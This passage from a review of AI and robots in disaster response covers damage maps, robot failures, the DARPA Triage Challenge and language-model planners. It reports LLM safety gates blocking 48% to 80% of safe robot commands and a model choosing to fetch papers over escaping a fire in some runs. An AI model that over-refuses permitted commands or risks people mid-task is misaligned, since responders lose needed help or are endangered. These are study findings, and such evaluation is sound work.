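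All these scores also depend on who decides the right answer. CLARKE's test labels came from people looking at the same drone images, which don't show a collapsed floor under an intact roof. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's satellite system of the same name, in which an analyst labels part of a new scene and the system trains a small model for that scene alone. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, it found 96% of the damaged buildings in one area and 86% in another, as judged by people reading the images. When independent researchers compared Microsoft's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye with ground truth for health facilities, it had found only 43% of the damaged ones, though it got 94% of the undamaged ones right. Earthquakes and hurricanes damage buildings differently, so the method of checking doesn't explain the whole gap, but a map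 that agrees with expert readers can still miss a lot of the damage a ground team would find.

### Roads that nobody checks

CLARKE also labelled roads after Debby and Helene as clear, partly affected or fully affected. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment*, tested the road model on the same four unseen disasters. With corrected road lines, it recognised clear roads well (F1 of 0.912), but it did poorly on fully affected roads (0.263) and was almost useless for partly affected ones (0.005).

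In Florida, the system correctly identified some fallen trees, but it also marked an open road as damaged because the line on the map ran beside the road instead of along it. Practitioners later told the researchers that people had immediately inspected roads marked as damaged to see whether their vehicles could get through, and had largely ignored the "clear" labels because there were so many. Since this evidence comes from conversations rather than an experiment, we don't know how common this behavior was, but it is a natural way for busy people to use a map.

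The practitioners also said they could tolerate false alarms far more easily than missed damage, but their way of checking catches only the false alarms.

Suppose a map has 1,000 road segments and 100 of them are blocked. The model misses 20 of the blocked segments and wrongly marks 60 open ones as blocked.

| | Marked blocked | Marked clear |
|---|---|---|
| Really blocked | 80 | 20 |
| Really open | 60 | 840 |

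Reviewers inspect all 140 flagged segments and make no mistakes. They clear the 60 false alarms, so every remaining "blocked" label is correct. But the map still shows the 20 missed segments as clear roads. Better training or a second reviewer would not help, because reviewers look only at flagged segments. After the review, the map still finds 80% of the blockages, although people may now trust it more because experts have checked it.

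At a miss rate of 20 in 860 "clear" segments, a convoy that crosses 30 of these segments has about an even chance of meeting at least one blockage, if the misses are scattered at random.

Drivers rely on the "clear" labels most when software plans their route. CLARKE includes a planner that shows routes around damaged roads, according to a course description from Texas A&M. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that emergency managers at exercises in Florida strongly preferred these route maps. A detour around the flagged roads consists almost entirely of roads that nobody has checked.

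The obvious remedy is to inspect all of a chosen route, including the parts marked clear, before sending anyone along it. That means looking at 30 segments instead of 860. An agency can also check a random sample of the "clear" labels. In the example, a sample of 50 would contain about one blocked road on average, and none about 30% of the time. The sample won't reveal every miss, but it gives a rough idea of how many there are. HASTE includes this kind of check in its reports. An analyst labels a sample of buildings, and the software estimates the share of the damage that the map found.

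Damage maps are also more useful when they distinguish undamaged buildings from those hidden from view. After Melissa, clouds hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in the Black River area, and HASTE marked them as unknown. If it had marked them as undamaged, more than half of the buildings would have looked safe. CLARKE's road model cautiously treats roads it cannot assess as fully affected, which at least prompts someone to check them.

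Such caution has limits, however. In the 2026 exercise, the road model marked 35.3% of the total road length as damaged, when about 5% actually was. On one map it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. The main cause was again road lines that did not match the image, and shadows and dark tar added to the errors. If a third of the roads carry a warning and most warnings are false, crews may soon stop checking them.

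Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road model is not ready for operational use, although they had found in their road study that it offered operational value early in a disaster, when there is little other information. The exercise is better evidence about false alarms because it covered more new maps and the researchers had inspected the imagery themselves. But it included little real damage, so it provides almost no evidence of how many blocked roads the model misses.

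Under the group's procedure, a data manager examines the whole map before it goes out. According to the exercise report, this person must be skilled in machine learning. Such a reviewer will stop a map that is four-fifths red, but could easily miss an error about a single tree across a street if the rest of the map looks plausible.

### When half right is good enough

Practitioners seem to worry less about accuracy than researchers do. Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that Florida officials in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined disaster, were open to working with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day. DroneXL (2025) reports that one such exercise took place at the state's emergency management office in April 2025.

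People stated this preference in a rehearsal, according to one of the system's developers, but other evidence points the same way. When the group trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, only one question was about how well the model performed, and most were about how its output would fit into existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

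An accuracy of 50% is twice as good as guessing if the model has to choose among four levels of damage, but no better than guessing if it only has to choose between "damaged" and "undamaged" and the two are equally common. Where nine buildings in ten are undamaged, as in the 2026 exercise, a map that marks every building as undamaged is 90% accurate but useless. A manager would learn more from the share of destroyed houses that the map correctly marks, and the share of houses marked as destroyed that really are.

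Rough labels can be good enough for choosing between areas. If two neighbourhoods have 200 houses each, with 100 destroyed in the first and 20 in the second, a model that finds only half of the destroyed houses and wrongly marks 5% of the others would count 55 in the first and 19 in the second. Both counts are too low, the first by almost half, but a commander who used them to decide where to send the first survey team would still choose the right neighbourhood. The same effect appears in real data from the Turkish health facilities. When the researchers pooled predictions over an area instead of taking each building separately, the share of damaged facilities that the map identified rose from 43% to 71%, but false alarms also increased.

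Ranking neighbourhoods by damage only works if the errors are spread fairly evenly among them. If trees hide the roofs in one neighbourhood, or its image is blurrier, the ranking may be wrong. Sending the next drone to the wrong place wastes about an hour, and sending a stock of tarpaulins there wastes perhaps a day. For decisions like these, 50% accuracy is acceptable on the first day.

Relying on the map is a bad choice when the decision concerns one building or one road and is hard to reverse. The map misses 50 of the 100 destroyed houses in the first neighbourhood, so a search team cannot use it to decide which houses to skip. An ambulance dispatcher should not treat a "clear" label as proof that a bridge is standing, and an aid office should not reject a family's claim because their roof looked intact from above.

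Most people who survive being trapped in an earthquake are out within 24 hours, so a map that arrives after a day is too late to guide most rescues, though it can still help with shelter, supplies and detailed inspections. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, even a one-day deadline would have been hard to meet, since the imagery alone took about a day to reach the model.

### Vision-language models

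A newer approach is to show the images to a general vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, and ask it what is damaged. The agency would not need thousands of labelled examples, and it could change its definition of damage by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. But the model generates its answers as text, so hallucination becomes a risk again. *Instruct-ICL* (Zarbaft, 2026), a study of question-answering about drone images of floods, warns that such models often give wrong answers with reasoning that seems valid.

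Ung, Habault and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques*, tested four of these models, without special training for the task, on drone photographs from two earlier US hurricanes. The models located buildings poorly. On a strict measure of how well they drew boxes around buildings, GPT-5.1 and two small open models scored almost zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.36 on one set of images and 0.07 on the other, while Grounding DINO, a dedicated object detector, scored 0.50 and 0.45 without extra training.

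The researchers then let the detector draw the boxes and asked the language models only to judge the damage. On images from Hurricane Michael, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's typical counting error from 2.1 buildings to about 1.0, using a detector trained on 100 labelled images. A detector that did both tasks was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.97, but needed about 4,000 labelled images. Needing fewer labelled images helps in a new disaster, when few are available and there is little time to make more.

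On the flood images, the most accurate counts came from one of the small open models working without boxes, and adding boxes made its counts worse. A box may cut out the surrounding water that shows a house is flooded. The answer key is also doubtful, because some dry houses seem to be labelled as flooded when water had cut off the road to them. In both image sets, the training and test portions contain overlapping photographs from the same flights, which probably inflates the trained detector's scores.

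Those models are now about a year old. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, tested newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on pairs of satellite images from before and after 15 disasters. They compared the two models with four specialised image models, each trained separately for every question, and with their own system, SIREN. The table gives the average error in the count for each pair of images and includes only the best of the four specialised models, SatlasPretrain.

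| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments | Time for eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.6 seconds |
| SatlasPretrain | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 1.7 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 98 seconds |
| Always answering zero | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.73 | – |

Claude Opus 5.5 counted blocked roads better than all four specialised models, although it had no training for the task. It was clearly worse at counting damaged buildings. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on roads than a program that always answers zero. It ran at its lowest reasoning setting, which the researchers chose after a small trial with mixed results, so it might do somewhat better at another setting.

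The specialised systems are also faster. Gupta and colleagues estimate that processing an area of 100 square kilometres would take SIREN 1.6 minutes, Claude about an hour and a half and GPT four hours. An agency could shorten the longer times by sending many requests at once, if its connection could handle them. The study used satellite images with pixels 80 centimetres wide, and the models may do better or worse on drone photographs, which are much more detailed.

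Vision-language models have weaknesses besides counting. *DisasterInsight* (2026), which tests them with questions about satellite images, found that they were better at assessing visible damage than at working out what a building is used for or writing a report that stays true to the image. Extra training improved results on several of the tasks but did not close the gap. This matters because a commander wants to know what the damaged buildings are used for, such as which one is a school.

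SIREN suggests a more limited role for the language model. Image models first label each building and road, and a short program then counts the ones that fit the question, such as destroyed homes with no clear road nearby. The language model only has to turn the commander's question into that program. If the answer looks odd, an analyst can check which buildings the program counted and which it left out. The researchers wrote the programs for their main tests by hand, so those tests don't show how often a language model would misinterpret the question.

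## Robots at disaster sites: tasks and physical failures

The drones that supplied CLARKE's imagery only had to fly over the damage and take photographs. Robots that work beside a fire or inside a building also have to withstand the conditions there. Many of their failures are physical and unrelated to AI, such as a track coming off, a cable catching on a corner, or a lens getting wet.

Machines and operators usually divide the work as follows, although products differ.

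| Machine | What the machine controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Drone mapping a fire or finding hotspots | Altitude, balance and the planned flight path | Where to fly and what the images mean |
| Drone igniting a controlled burn | The flight path and the spacing of the drops | Where to burn, when to start and when to stop |
| Tracked robot with a water cannon | Almost nothing | Driving, aiming and water flow |
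| Four-legged robot in a damaged building | Balance and where to put each foot | The route, the camera and any arm |
| Robots in recent triage competitions | Searching, locating and assessing casualties, for most of a run | Taking over when needed, and all medical care |

### Drones over wildfires

A hotspot is ground that still smoulders after the flames have passed, and wind can reignite it. A drone's thermal camera shows it as a bright patch, and a crew walks there to put it out. Hossain reports that specialists flew a drone to find hotspots at the Timber Fire near Big Sur, California, on 30 August 2026. The camera detects only surface heat, so it can miss a fire burning among roots or show a sun-warmed rock as a bright patch, and crews still check the ground by hand.

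Ignition drones burn away vegetation before the main fire reaches it. They drop plastic spheres about the size of table-tennis balls. The drone injects a second chemical into each sphere just before release, and the sphere catches fire on the ground shortly afterwards. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* shows a drone doing this in August 2020 for a crew from the San Juan National Forest in Colorado. The older methods, walking the fire line with a torch or dropping the spheres from a low-flying helicopter, put people at risk. But a supervisor cannot recall a sphere that a drone has dropped on the wrong side of the line.

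More automated coordination is still in development. In July 2026, Caltech was still asking firefighters what they needed from *mITRAR* (2026), a platform meant to combine wildfire data and quickly propose a response.

### The Los Angeles fire robot

The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) got the idea for its robot when one of its members saw the Paris fire brigade's Colossus at the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019, according to FireRescue1's *From Paris to Los Angeles*. The Colossus weighs 1,100 pounds and resembles a small tank. The LAFD put its own robot, a Thermite RS3, into service in October 2020.

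The RS3 is a tracked vehicle with a water cannon that delivers up to 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) a minute. A firefighter drives it with a handheld controller while watching its video, according to the LAFD. LAFRA, the city's firefighters' relief association, says it weighs 3,500 pounds and can pump for up to 20 hours. An optional front plow pushes debris aside.

On its first day, the RS3 went to a fire in two textile buildings downtown. Futurism's *This Firefighting Robot Looks Absolutely Awesome* reports that it was the first to attack the flames and that its operator used the plow to break into one of the buildings. Ralph Terrazas, then the department's chief, said he could accept losing the $272,000 machine but not a firefighter. Firehouse's *Watch LAFD Robot Assist at Major Commercial Fire* includes video of the robot working on hot spots at a furniture business in April 2021.

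At a later fire, some time after August 2025, the LAFD used such a robot to fight burning debris in a tunnel beneath a wooden parking structure and keep crews out of the toxic smoke, according to Nicol in *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel*. Firefighters still had to judge whether the structure above was sound, and they closed the area because they could not tell until the fire was completely out.

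After about six years, the department makes modest claims for the technology. Richard Diede, the captain who supervises its heavy equipment, argues in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the technology's greatest value is keeping crews out of places they might not survive. The LAFD says that the RS3 is "not the answer to all types of firefighting". Accounts of single fires support the claim about safety, but calculating a failure rate would require a log of every call, the hours the robot ran and each time it stopped.

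Firefighting robots that need less human steering have mostly appeared in demonstrations. The World Economic Forum's *These robo fire-fighters tackle blazes too dangerous for humans* (2019) describes two that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries showed in Tokyo, one with a water cannon and one that lays hose, both meant for petrochemical plants. Crawford's *Blaze-Battling Bots Ahead* reports that Griffith University in Australia has developed software that lets several fire robots work together, but that its engineers have not yet tested it with more than one real vehicle.

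### Rubble and contaminated buildings

A parking garage in lower Manhattan partly collapsed on 18 April 2023, killing one person. The building was too unstable for firefighters to keep searching it, so New York's fire department sent in a four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and then flew drones inside. An operator guided the robot, which sent back video but did not have to lift or open anything, as is typical of robots' work in collapsed buildings.

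After the earthquake in Myanmar on 28 March 2025, Singapore's rescue team brought ten live cockroaches, each fitted with a small electronic backpack and an infrared camera. Engineers steered the insects with electrical pulses. Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which helped develop them, said this deployment was their first use in the field. The insects found no survivors, but they started searching about three days after the earthquake, when few people were likely to be alive in the rubble, so the result is weak evidence of how well they search.

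Problems are better documented at the Fukushima nuclear plant, because its owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), has had to explain each delay in public. TEPCO was trying to pick up a piece of melted fuel from the Unit 2 reactor with a remotely operated telescopic arm about 22 metres long. In August 2024, workers stopped before starting because they had misordered the pipes that push the arm. In September, the cameras at its tip stopped sending images, and TEPCO suspected radiation was the cause. After workers replaced the cameras, the arm brought out about 0.7 grams in November and about 0.2 grams more in April 2025. Because this was planned work 13 years after the accident, workers had time to stop and repair the machine, but a rescue team would have lost its chance at the first delay.

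War has made such robots more routine in Ukraine, where rescuers use them to fight fires and clear rubble after Russian strikes, according to UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots That Help Save Your Life After a Russian Strike*.

### How the machines fail

A tracked robot turns by running one track faster than the other, which drags both sideways over the ground. Loose debris can then wedge under a track and force it off. A water cannon also pushes the robot backward. By the fire service's standard formula, a flow of 2,500 gallons a minute at a nozzle pressure of 100 pounds per square inch produces about 1,260 pounds of recoil, more than a third of the RS3's weight. Rubber tracks can resist that force on dry concrete but may slide on wet ash. The hose is also heavy. If its inside diameter is 12.5 centimetres, every 50 metres holds about 600 kilograms of water.

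*Snagged tethers.* A cable can supply power and keep a robot in contact where radio fails, but it rubs against every corner it passes. If the coefficient of friction between cable and wall is 0.3, each right-angled corner multiplies the pull needed by about 1.6, so after four corners the robot must pull 6.6 times as hard as on a straight path. A cable caught on a pipe will not move at all. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2013) describe losing their robot Quince this way in *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants Using Mobile Rescue Robots*. Its communication cable failed inside the Unit 2 building in October 2011, and the robot stayed there.

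Thick smoke or dust can block a robot's cameras and laser sensors. A laser sensor, or lidar, measures distance by timing how long a pulse of light takes to return. Smoke or dust reflects some of the light back early, so open space can look like a wall. Ordinary cameras show only grey. Fire robots carry thermal cameras because they work through much more smoke, but they don't work through glass or water, and very hot gas can hide what lies behind it.

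A robot's steel body tolerates far more heat than the batteries, cables and camera seals inside it. A robot can look undamaged when it leaves a hot room and fail minutes later as the heat spreads inwards.

A firefighting robot gets wet from its own spray, and flood water carries grit into a robot's joints. Boston Dynamics rates Spot as protected against dust and splashes, but this rating does not cover falling into a flooded basement. A few drops of water on a camera lens can spoil the image.

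Boston Dynamics says Spot's battery lasts about 90 minutes without a payload. If the operator keeps 15 minutes in reserve, the robot has to turn back after 37 minutes, or sooner if it carries an arm or climbs stairs. Drones can fly for less time, often under 40 minutes.

Satellite navigation fails indoors, and signals reflected off tall buildings can shift a position fix by many metres. Without satellite navigation, a robot estimates its position by adding up its movements, measured with cameras, lidar and joint sensors, so small errors accumulate. After 300 metres, a 2% error is six metres, enough to place a casualty in the wrong room or behind the wrong wall.

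*Collisions with crewed aircraft.* On 9 January 2025, a hobbyist's drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that scoops water from lakes and the sea, over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice, the pilot had flown the drone more than a mile and a half and lost sight of it. The collision tore a hole about three by six inches in the plane's wing. The plane landed safely but was out of service for days while the fire burned. Responders' drones also share airspace with crewed aircraft. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, count 281 drone flights in the response to Hurricane Ian in Florida and report that the lack of central control over drones and crewed aircraft caused friction.

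A robot that fails in a corridor can block it for everyone else. Somebody must then decide whether to send in a person to retrieve the robot, which may expose that person to the danger the robot was meant to keep people away from.

### How often they fail

In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot in rescue and military use, including the search of the World Trade Center. The robots averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, 35 failures occurred in 32 days. The causes varied. Effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, caused half of the failures in one study, while the control system caused 54% in another.

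If failures come at random at a steady rate, a robot that fails every 6 hours on average has an 85% chance of completing a one-hour mission without a failure, but only a 14% chance of completing a 12-hour shift. If the robot averages 20 hours between failures, the chances are 95% and 55%. A team using such robots would need spares and someone who can repair them on site.

Those machines are more than twenty years old. Today's robots are probably much more reliable, but few operators publish the operating hours and stoppages needed to prove it. The closest recent substitute for that data is the share of competition runs that scored zero. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, where drones and ground robots find and assess casualties, 13 of 33 runs scored zero in 2024 and 3 of 18 in 2025, according to DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. Some weak teams had left by 2025, but the share also fell among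 the eight teams that competed in both years, from 7 of 24 to 2 of 16, even though the courses had become harder.

A team could score zero because its robot broke down, because it lost its points through wrong answers or, in 2025, because it fell short of a minimum standard. The figures therefore measure how often a whole system produced nothing useful, which matters more to a medic than the cause. They come from prototypes, so they are weak evidence about commercial robots. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* quotes Derek Paley, who leads the university's RoboScout team, as saying that there are "a million ways for a complex system like this to break". His team stages its own mass-casualty exercises before each event to find some of them.

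### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held three events to test whether robots could do the first round of sorting before medics arrive.

The first event, in September 2024, was fairly forgiving in both its tasks and its scoring. According to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to assess the casualties from at least a metre away and did not have to report the casualties' locations. For nine of the ten teams that scored any points, the final score equals the average of their best two runs out of three. DART, which came first, had runs of 79, 61 and 106, and RoboScout, which came third, had runs of 71, 37 and 75. Dropping the worst run is reasonable in a contest that rewards potential, but a commander at a real disaster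 cannot discard a bad run.

In 2025, DARPA added darkness, rough ground and moving obstacles. The table uses DARPA's results to rank the six best teams overall by how they did at night:

| Team | Attack on a C-130 aircraft | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
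| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |

DART scored 64% lower on the night course than on the aircraft course, and two teams it had beaten easily on the aircraft course came first and second at night. UAS-DTU more than doubled its score. The courses may not have offered the same number of points, so a drop in any one team's score is hard to interpret, but the change in rankings is informative. An agency that had bought the best system on the aircraft course would have had the fourth best on the night course.

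The finals took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. They began with four component tests, which DARPA's *Systems Competition* sets out:

1. Find as many casualties as possible within 15 minutes, with a penalty for each false alarm.
2. Pick out the severely injured within five minutes, with the casualties' positions given in advance.
3. Identify each injury, the casualty's alertness and the priority for evacuation.
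4. Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance. This test was optional.

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams that passed with full autonomy went on to work alongside human medics. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final scenario as a tornado at an outdoor market with 54 victims. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others walked around asking for help.

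RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three Spots, and DART won $500,000 as runner-up. But according to DARPA's list of winners, DART had won three of the four component tests, while RoboScout had won only the one for vital signs. The list doesn't include scores, so the margins may have been small. Even so, the team that worked best with medics did not have the best machine for finding and assessing casualties, so a buyer who compares only detection rates could make the wrong choice.

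DARPA describes the grand prize as going to the team that saved the most lives, but only 20% of the score came from the share of severely injured people whom medics treated before they "died". Half depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, and the remaining 30% on decisions about evacuation. Teams earned 15 bonus points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario, so an operator could steer for up to 12 minutes of a half-hour run without losing the bonus. The score doesn't measure how many more lives were saved because of the robots, since that would require medics to run the same course without robots.

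The courses resembled disasters in some ways, with smoke, rubble, extreme light, several floors and casualties who moved. But the casualties were actors, and Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions* points out that the robots do not roll patients over to feel for bleeding on the back, as medics often do. They may therefore miss a fatal wound. A RoboScout engineer warns in University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that the robot can easily miss half-buried casualties. The teams also knew months ahead when the simulated disaster would happen, and they arrived with charged batteries and the engineers who had built the machines.

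### XPRIZE Wildfire

In 2023, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, launched an $11 million wildfire contest with one track for detecting fires from space and one for responding to them autonomously. It announced the awards on 23 September 2026 (XPRIZE, 2026).

The original target for the autonomous track was to find and put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes anywhere in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, while leaving decoy fires alone. Speed matters because a drone can carry only enough water for a fire the size of a room, not one the size of a field. Ignoring decoys matters just as much, because if an area that large has 50 campfires and barbecues a day and a system mistakes 2% of them for wildfires, it will send out one needless mission a day, perhaps flying over people.

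An award shows that a team did best among the entrants on the day. A fire agency would also need to know how the system performs over a whole season, with strong winds, several fires at once and crewed planes in the same airspace. The ten-minute target leaves out most of what firefighters do at a large wildfire, since that work happens long after the first ten minutes.

### Legs and humanoids

Four-legged robots have moved beyond demonstrations. They were used in the Manhattan garage, and Petrillo reports in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* that New York's fire department operates two Spots, one with cameras and a sensor and one with an arm. Legs help the robots climb stairs and cross gaps that stop small wheeled robots, and Spot balances on its own. So far, these robots have shown that they can carry a camera into a dangerous building and come back.

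Other agencies are still testing legged robots. *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security brought first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess Cerberus, a version of Spot with an arm and room for environmental sensors. Operators moved it remotely. A month later, RoboScout's Spots did far more by themselves at Disaster City, so legged robots can now do quite a bit more than agencies let them do. Agencies have good reason to wait, since one prize does not show how often such a system fails.

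Humanoids have accomplished much less. DARPA tested them in its Robotics Challenge, which it started after the Fukushima accident. At an earlier stage, the tasks included climbing a ladder, opening valves and connecting a fire hose. DVIDS reported that the programme's manager, Gill Pratt, then wanted to move "from an engineer's test to an authentic test". Twenty-three teams entered the finals in June 2015, and South Korea's Team KAIST won, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Only three teams completed all eight tasks. Many of the robots fell, and people had to lift nearly all of those back up.

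Humanoids have improved much since then, but the evidence for using them in emergencies still comes almost entirely from contests and trials. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* that the Army was holding a competition in October 2026 to explore possible uses for them. Humanoids are attractive mainly because they could use doors, ladders and tools made for people, but at a disaster site the ladder may be bent and the door jammed. A two-legged robot that slips also has farther to fall than a four-legged one like Spot.

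## Language models that plan for robots

A person turned the goal into movements for most of the robots described so far. An operator decided that the tracked robot should go through the left-hand door, then drove it there. Language models could take over part of this work. An operator could ask for two drones to check the collapsed building with the red roof while a third relays their signal, and software would work out the coordinates, routes, sensors and order of flights.

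### Two designs and where to check them

In the first design, a language model turns the instruction into a list of steps, such as "go to the north entrance" and "photograph the stairwell". It chooses the steps from a set of actions that engineers have written and tested. Conventional software then carries them out, so the language model never controls a motor.

The second design is the vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements directly. The strict definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes models that only pick from ready-made skills. A vision-language-action model can learn a movement from recordings of people steering a robot, so engineers don't have to program each skill. But its output is a stream of numbers, such as how far to shift the gripper in the next twentieth of a second, and nobody can tell from those numbers that the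 robot is about to turn the wrong valve.

Samani and Atkeson (2026) distinguish three kinds of independent check in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*. The table shows how each applies to the two designs.

| Check | Language model plus conventional software | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Validator, before the robot starts | Can reject the whole plan, which a person can also read | Has no written plan to examine |
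| Filter, as each command goes out | Can block or change a movement, for example near a wall | Works the same way |
| Monitor, during the movement | Can hand control to a simple fallback, such as stopping | Works the same way |

A filter can keep an arm away from a wall, but it has no information about which valve the operator meant. The second design therefore lacks the check best suited to catching a misunderstanding.

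*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) reports outdoor tests of the first design. The system, SPINE, uses the language model GPT-4o to propose steps for a wheeled robot. A validator then checks that each command is correctly written, that the robot can reach the place on its map, and that the path to any unexplored spot is clear. If a command fails a check, the validator returns the reason and the model tries again.

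The robot completed 12 of 14 missions. Both failures occurred on the longest missions, which averaged 1.2 kilometres, and the causes were lost communication and drift in the robot's position estimate. In two other missions, a person had to take over briefly because the robot failed to detect an obstacle. In a separate test, a drone using a smaller model confused the northern and southern car parks. Checking whether a place is reachable cannot catch that mistake, because the drone could reach both.

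A language model should not validate its own plans. Samani and Atkeson describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 solved block-stacking puzzles. Only 40 of its first 100 plans were valid, but 88 were valid after a conventional program pointed out the errors and GPT-4 revised its plans. When GPT-4 checked plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

Models have become much better planners since then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested several models on 360 new planning tasks and checked every answer with a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini's advantage varied by type of task. It solved only 16 of the 45 tasks about rovers, while one conventional planner solved 34. Conventional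 planners are also far cheaper to run.

Those tasks came with a complete and correct description of the world and a single clear goal. In a disaster, goals may compete. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, asked models which way to go in a burning building and mentioned that important thesis papers were elsewhere inside. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 of 100 runs, the papers in 32 and a server room in one. GPT-5 chose the exit every time, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash, the predecessor of 2.5 Flash, so a newer model is not necessarily safer. All 100 runs used the same scenario, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how a model would do in other buildings.

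A safety gate can also block too many safe commands. A crew under pressure would probably switch off a gate that blocked half of its orders. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every unsafe command but also blocked 48.2% and 79.5% of the safe ones, respectively. The paper's own gate, SafeGate, stopped every unsafe command and let through more than 90% of the safe ones.

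### LLM-CRF, a planner for search drones

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, built LLM-CRF, a system of the first design that lets one operator direct a group of drones. It works as follows:

1. The operator speaks or marks a spot on an image. One model transcribes the speech, and another identifies objects in the drones' video.
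2. A language model combines this with the conversation so far and the state of the drones. It writes down the operator's intention in a fixed format: the task, the target, its priority, the area, and any constraints, such as using the thermal camera.
3. The model looks up the drones' limits, standard search tactics and the commands the drones accept. It then divides the task among the drones, puts the steps in order and writes a program.
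4. The operator sees a short summary and the program, and can open the model's reasoning.
5. If the operator rejects the plan and explains why, the model writes another. If the operator approves it, the drones run the program.

The researchers tested LLM-CRF in a simulator with ten operators, from novices to experts. Each operator tried four methods in ten randomly generated disaster scenes, which makes 100 missions per method. One drone mapped obstacles from above, a second searched for survivors at low altitude, and a third relayed the signal. The whole mission failed if a drone collided, lost its link or flew into a zone of strong wind.

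| Method | Successful missions | Area searched | Survivors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87.0% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 1,295 seconds |
| Language model without the added knowledge and examples | 11.0% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 393 seconds |
| LLM-CRF without operator review | 62.0% | 92.3% | 79.8% | 387 seconds |
| Full LLM-CRF | 94.0% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 463 seconds |

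The most convincing result is that the review raised mission success from 62% to 94% while adding little more than a minute. The comparison with manual work is weaker. A gap of seven missions in a hundred could be due to chance, and the large time saving is relative to people who had to write and debug Python code, which rescue pilots don't normally do. A comparison with an ordinary flight-planning app, where the pilot draws a search area on a map, would be more useful to an agency.

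Ji and colleagues describe the approval step in LLM-CRF as "human-in-the-loop" but call the system as a whole "human-on-the-loop". LLM-CRF has a human in the loop because the drones cannot start until a person approves the plan. However, that person approves an entire program rather than each movement. Once the drones are flying, the operator is no longer in the loop, and is on the loop only if there is a way to stop them.

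Wind zones caused half of the failures when nobody reviewed the plans. They appeared at random places after the first minute. Approval before take-off helps only if the zones have already appeared, so the operators must have either noticed them during the review or sent corrections during the flight. The paper also says that running only approved code completely removes the risk of language model errors during execution. That claim is too strong, because an operator can approve code that contains a mistake, and six of the 100 reviewed missions still failed.

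LLM-CRF also depends on good sensor data, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated survivors were motionless heat sources that a thermal camera could easily detect. On a real camera, a sun-warmed car roof may look like a person, and someone under concrete may not show up at all. The language model would then write a plan for the wrong place, and both the plan and the summary shown to the operator would look sensible.

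### Checking the order of events

For the validator, some researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic and gives each an exact meaning, so a program can test whether a plan obeys a rule. Suppose a commander tells a robot: "Do not enter until the gas is off, and eventually search sector B." In temporal logic this becomes:

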